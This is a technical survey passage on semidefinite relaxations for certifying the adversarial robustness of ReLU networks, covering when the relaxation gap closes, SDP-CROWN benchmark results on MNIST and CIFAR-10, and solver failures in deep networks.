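In 2020 Zhang gave a geometric explanation of when the gap closes. The relaxation replaces every number by a vector, and a fixed unit vector e represents the constant 1. A neuron's value is the inner product of its vector with e. If y is the vector of the weighted sum, the condition z(z − y) ≤ 0 confines the output vector z to the ball that has y as a diameter. The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y leave only a cap of this ball. When y points in the same direction as e or the opposite one, the cap shrinks to the single correct output. When y points in any other direction, the cap has some height, so the relaxation can allow too large an output. If y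 has length 2 and lies at 60° to e, it represents a weighted sum of 1, so the correct output is 1, but the relaxation allows 1.5.

The relaxation is exact in Zhang's sense when all vectors in every optimal solution are parallel to e. In the modified attack problem described earlier, the last hidden layer must be within a distance ρ of a target. With one layer, this condition confines the output vector to a ball around the target, and the ball's nearest point to the origin lies on the line through e. With two layers, the vectors of the first layer must lie beyond a hyperbola. Moving along a hyperbola away from that line barely increases the distance from the origin at first, so a solution with vectors that aren't parallel to e can have a lower objective value.

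A redundant ReLU is enough to show the effect. The function max(0, max(0, x)) is the same as max(0, x). Let the original input be −1, the target 1 and ρ = 0.4. The input has to move to 0.6, a distance of 1.6. The relaxation of the one-layer network gives exactly 1.6, but for the two-layer network it gives

2√(1 − ρ²) − ρ ≈ 1.43.

The two-layer relaxation is in fact loose for every ρ between 0 and 1.

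Zhang tested this on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, using the activations of a different image as the target. In 1,000 trials per setting, the solver found a rank-one solution up to 100% of the time when the network was cut off after one layer and never when it had two or more. The solver used local search to look for solutions of rank at most two. Local search can get stuck, but Zhang found that it consistently succeeded when the relaxation was exact. The success rates don't measure how large the gap was in trials without an exact solution. A certificate needs only a bound on the right side of its threshold, so it can succeed without an exact solution.

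### Larger networks

In 2025, Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on several networks, including an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the perturbation could have a Euclidean length of up to 1. On 200 images, PGD showed that at most 54% were both correctly classified and robust. The full semidefinite relaxation certified 53%, leaving two images undecided. SDP-CROWN, which uses a semidefinite argument only to tighten the linear bounds it passes between layers, certified 32.5%. At least 20.5 of the 21.5 percentage points between SDP-CROWN and the PGD figure come from SDP-CROWN's simplifications, because the full relaxation proves those images robust.

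The full relaxation took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks, so the remaining measurements are only for SDP-CROWN. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

| Network | Neurons | Perturbation length | Not broken by PGD | Certified by SDP-CROWN | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 21.5% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 3% |
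| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5% | 46% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 9% |

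The undecided share does not consistently rise or fall with the number of neurons, but the table cannot isolate the effect of size because the architectures and some of the perturbations also differ. Chiu and colleagues also retrained all the networks to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes them easier to certify but less accurate. The fully connected network classifies only 79% of unaltered digits correctly.

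### Varying width and depth

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, varied width and depth separately and computed the exact optimum each time with a mixed-integer solver. Their networks had two inputs, each between −1 and 0.1, and weights and biases drawn at random between −1 and 1. One series had a single hidden layer of varying width, and the other had a varying number of hidden layers with four neurons each, with 100 networks per configuration. The standard semidefinite bound became steadily looser as either width or depth increased. A weak attack cannot explain this, because the bound was compared with the exact optimum.

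The same experiments tested the doubly nonnegative relaxation. It describes each neuron by two numbers, z and z − y, so requiring nonnegative entries in X adds many conditions on pairs of different neurons. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether this holds for larger, trained networks.

A faster way to solve the relaxation is to write X as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and search for the best Y. In the experiments, this search found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration. When it stops at a local optimum instead, the resulting number is not a valid bound on the network's output, so each answer needs a separate proof from multipliers. Finding the multipliers in these experiments meant solving another semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method doesn't yet produce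 certificates quickly.

Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, tested trained networks of different depths on the Iris data, a small set of flower measurements. With inputs changing by up to 0.15, the standard relaxation certified every test point for a network with five hidden layers and none for one with ten. Ma and Sojoudi had no exact values, but a stronger method, which adds constraints that cut off the relaxation's false solutions, certified 80% of the points for the ten-layer network. Those points are therefore robust, and the standard relaxation failed on them for a reason other than a lack of robustness. Its solutions suggest a relaxation gap, since the total variance of the random vector behind X, which is zero for an exact solution, rose from about 5·10⁻⁷ with five layers to 31 with ten.

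Multiplying linear constraints in pairs can tighten the relaxation when the products involve two different neurons, as the doubly nonnegative experiments show. Ma and Sojoudi also argue that such products cannot tighten it, but their proof covers only the product of z − y with itself, which is a square and so adds nothing.

### When the solver fails

Deep networks also cause the loss of strict feasibility mentioned in the first section, which is a problem for solvers. Ueda and colleagues trained five MNIST networks at each of seven depths, with 20 neurons per layer, and tried to certify ten images on each network. They counted a problem as solved if the values of X and of the multipliers agreed to within 10⁻⁶.

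| Layers | Standard relaxation | ReLU equations with a tolerance of 0.01 | No ranges for hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

These percentages measure how often the solver finished, not the distance between SDP and OPT. A relaxation that is not strictly feasible can still have a good optimal value. But an experiment that counts every unsolved problem as "not certified" would show the success rate collapsing at ten layers even if the relaxation gap stayed the same.

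One cause is a neuron that is off for every allowed input. Its range has an upper limit of zero, which forces E[z²] = 0. Strict feasibility requires every eigenvalue of X to be positive, which is impossible with a zero on the diagonal. Fast methods find and remove many, but not all, of these neurons beforehand. Neurons with very small weights have a similar effect, because E[z²] is at most E[y²] and the smallest eigenvalue of X is at most its smallest diagonal entry. Rescaling each layer's weights barely helped, solving only 8% of the ten-layer problems.

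Dropping the ranges for hidden neurons worked best, although it can loosen the relaxation. Ueda and colleagues found little loss of tightness, but they could compare bounds only on problems that every method solved. But in 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that without the constraints from those ranges, their relaxation left more than 90% of images uncertified. Their multi-layer network had up to 200 neurons per layer, while Ueda and colleagues used 20, so the ranges may matter more in wider networks.
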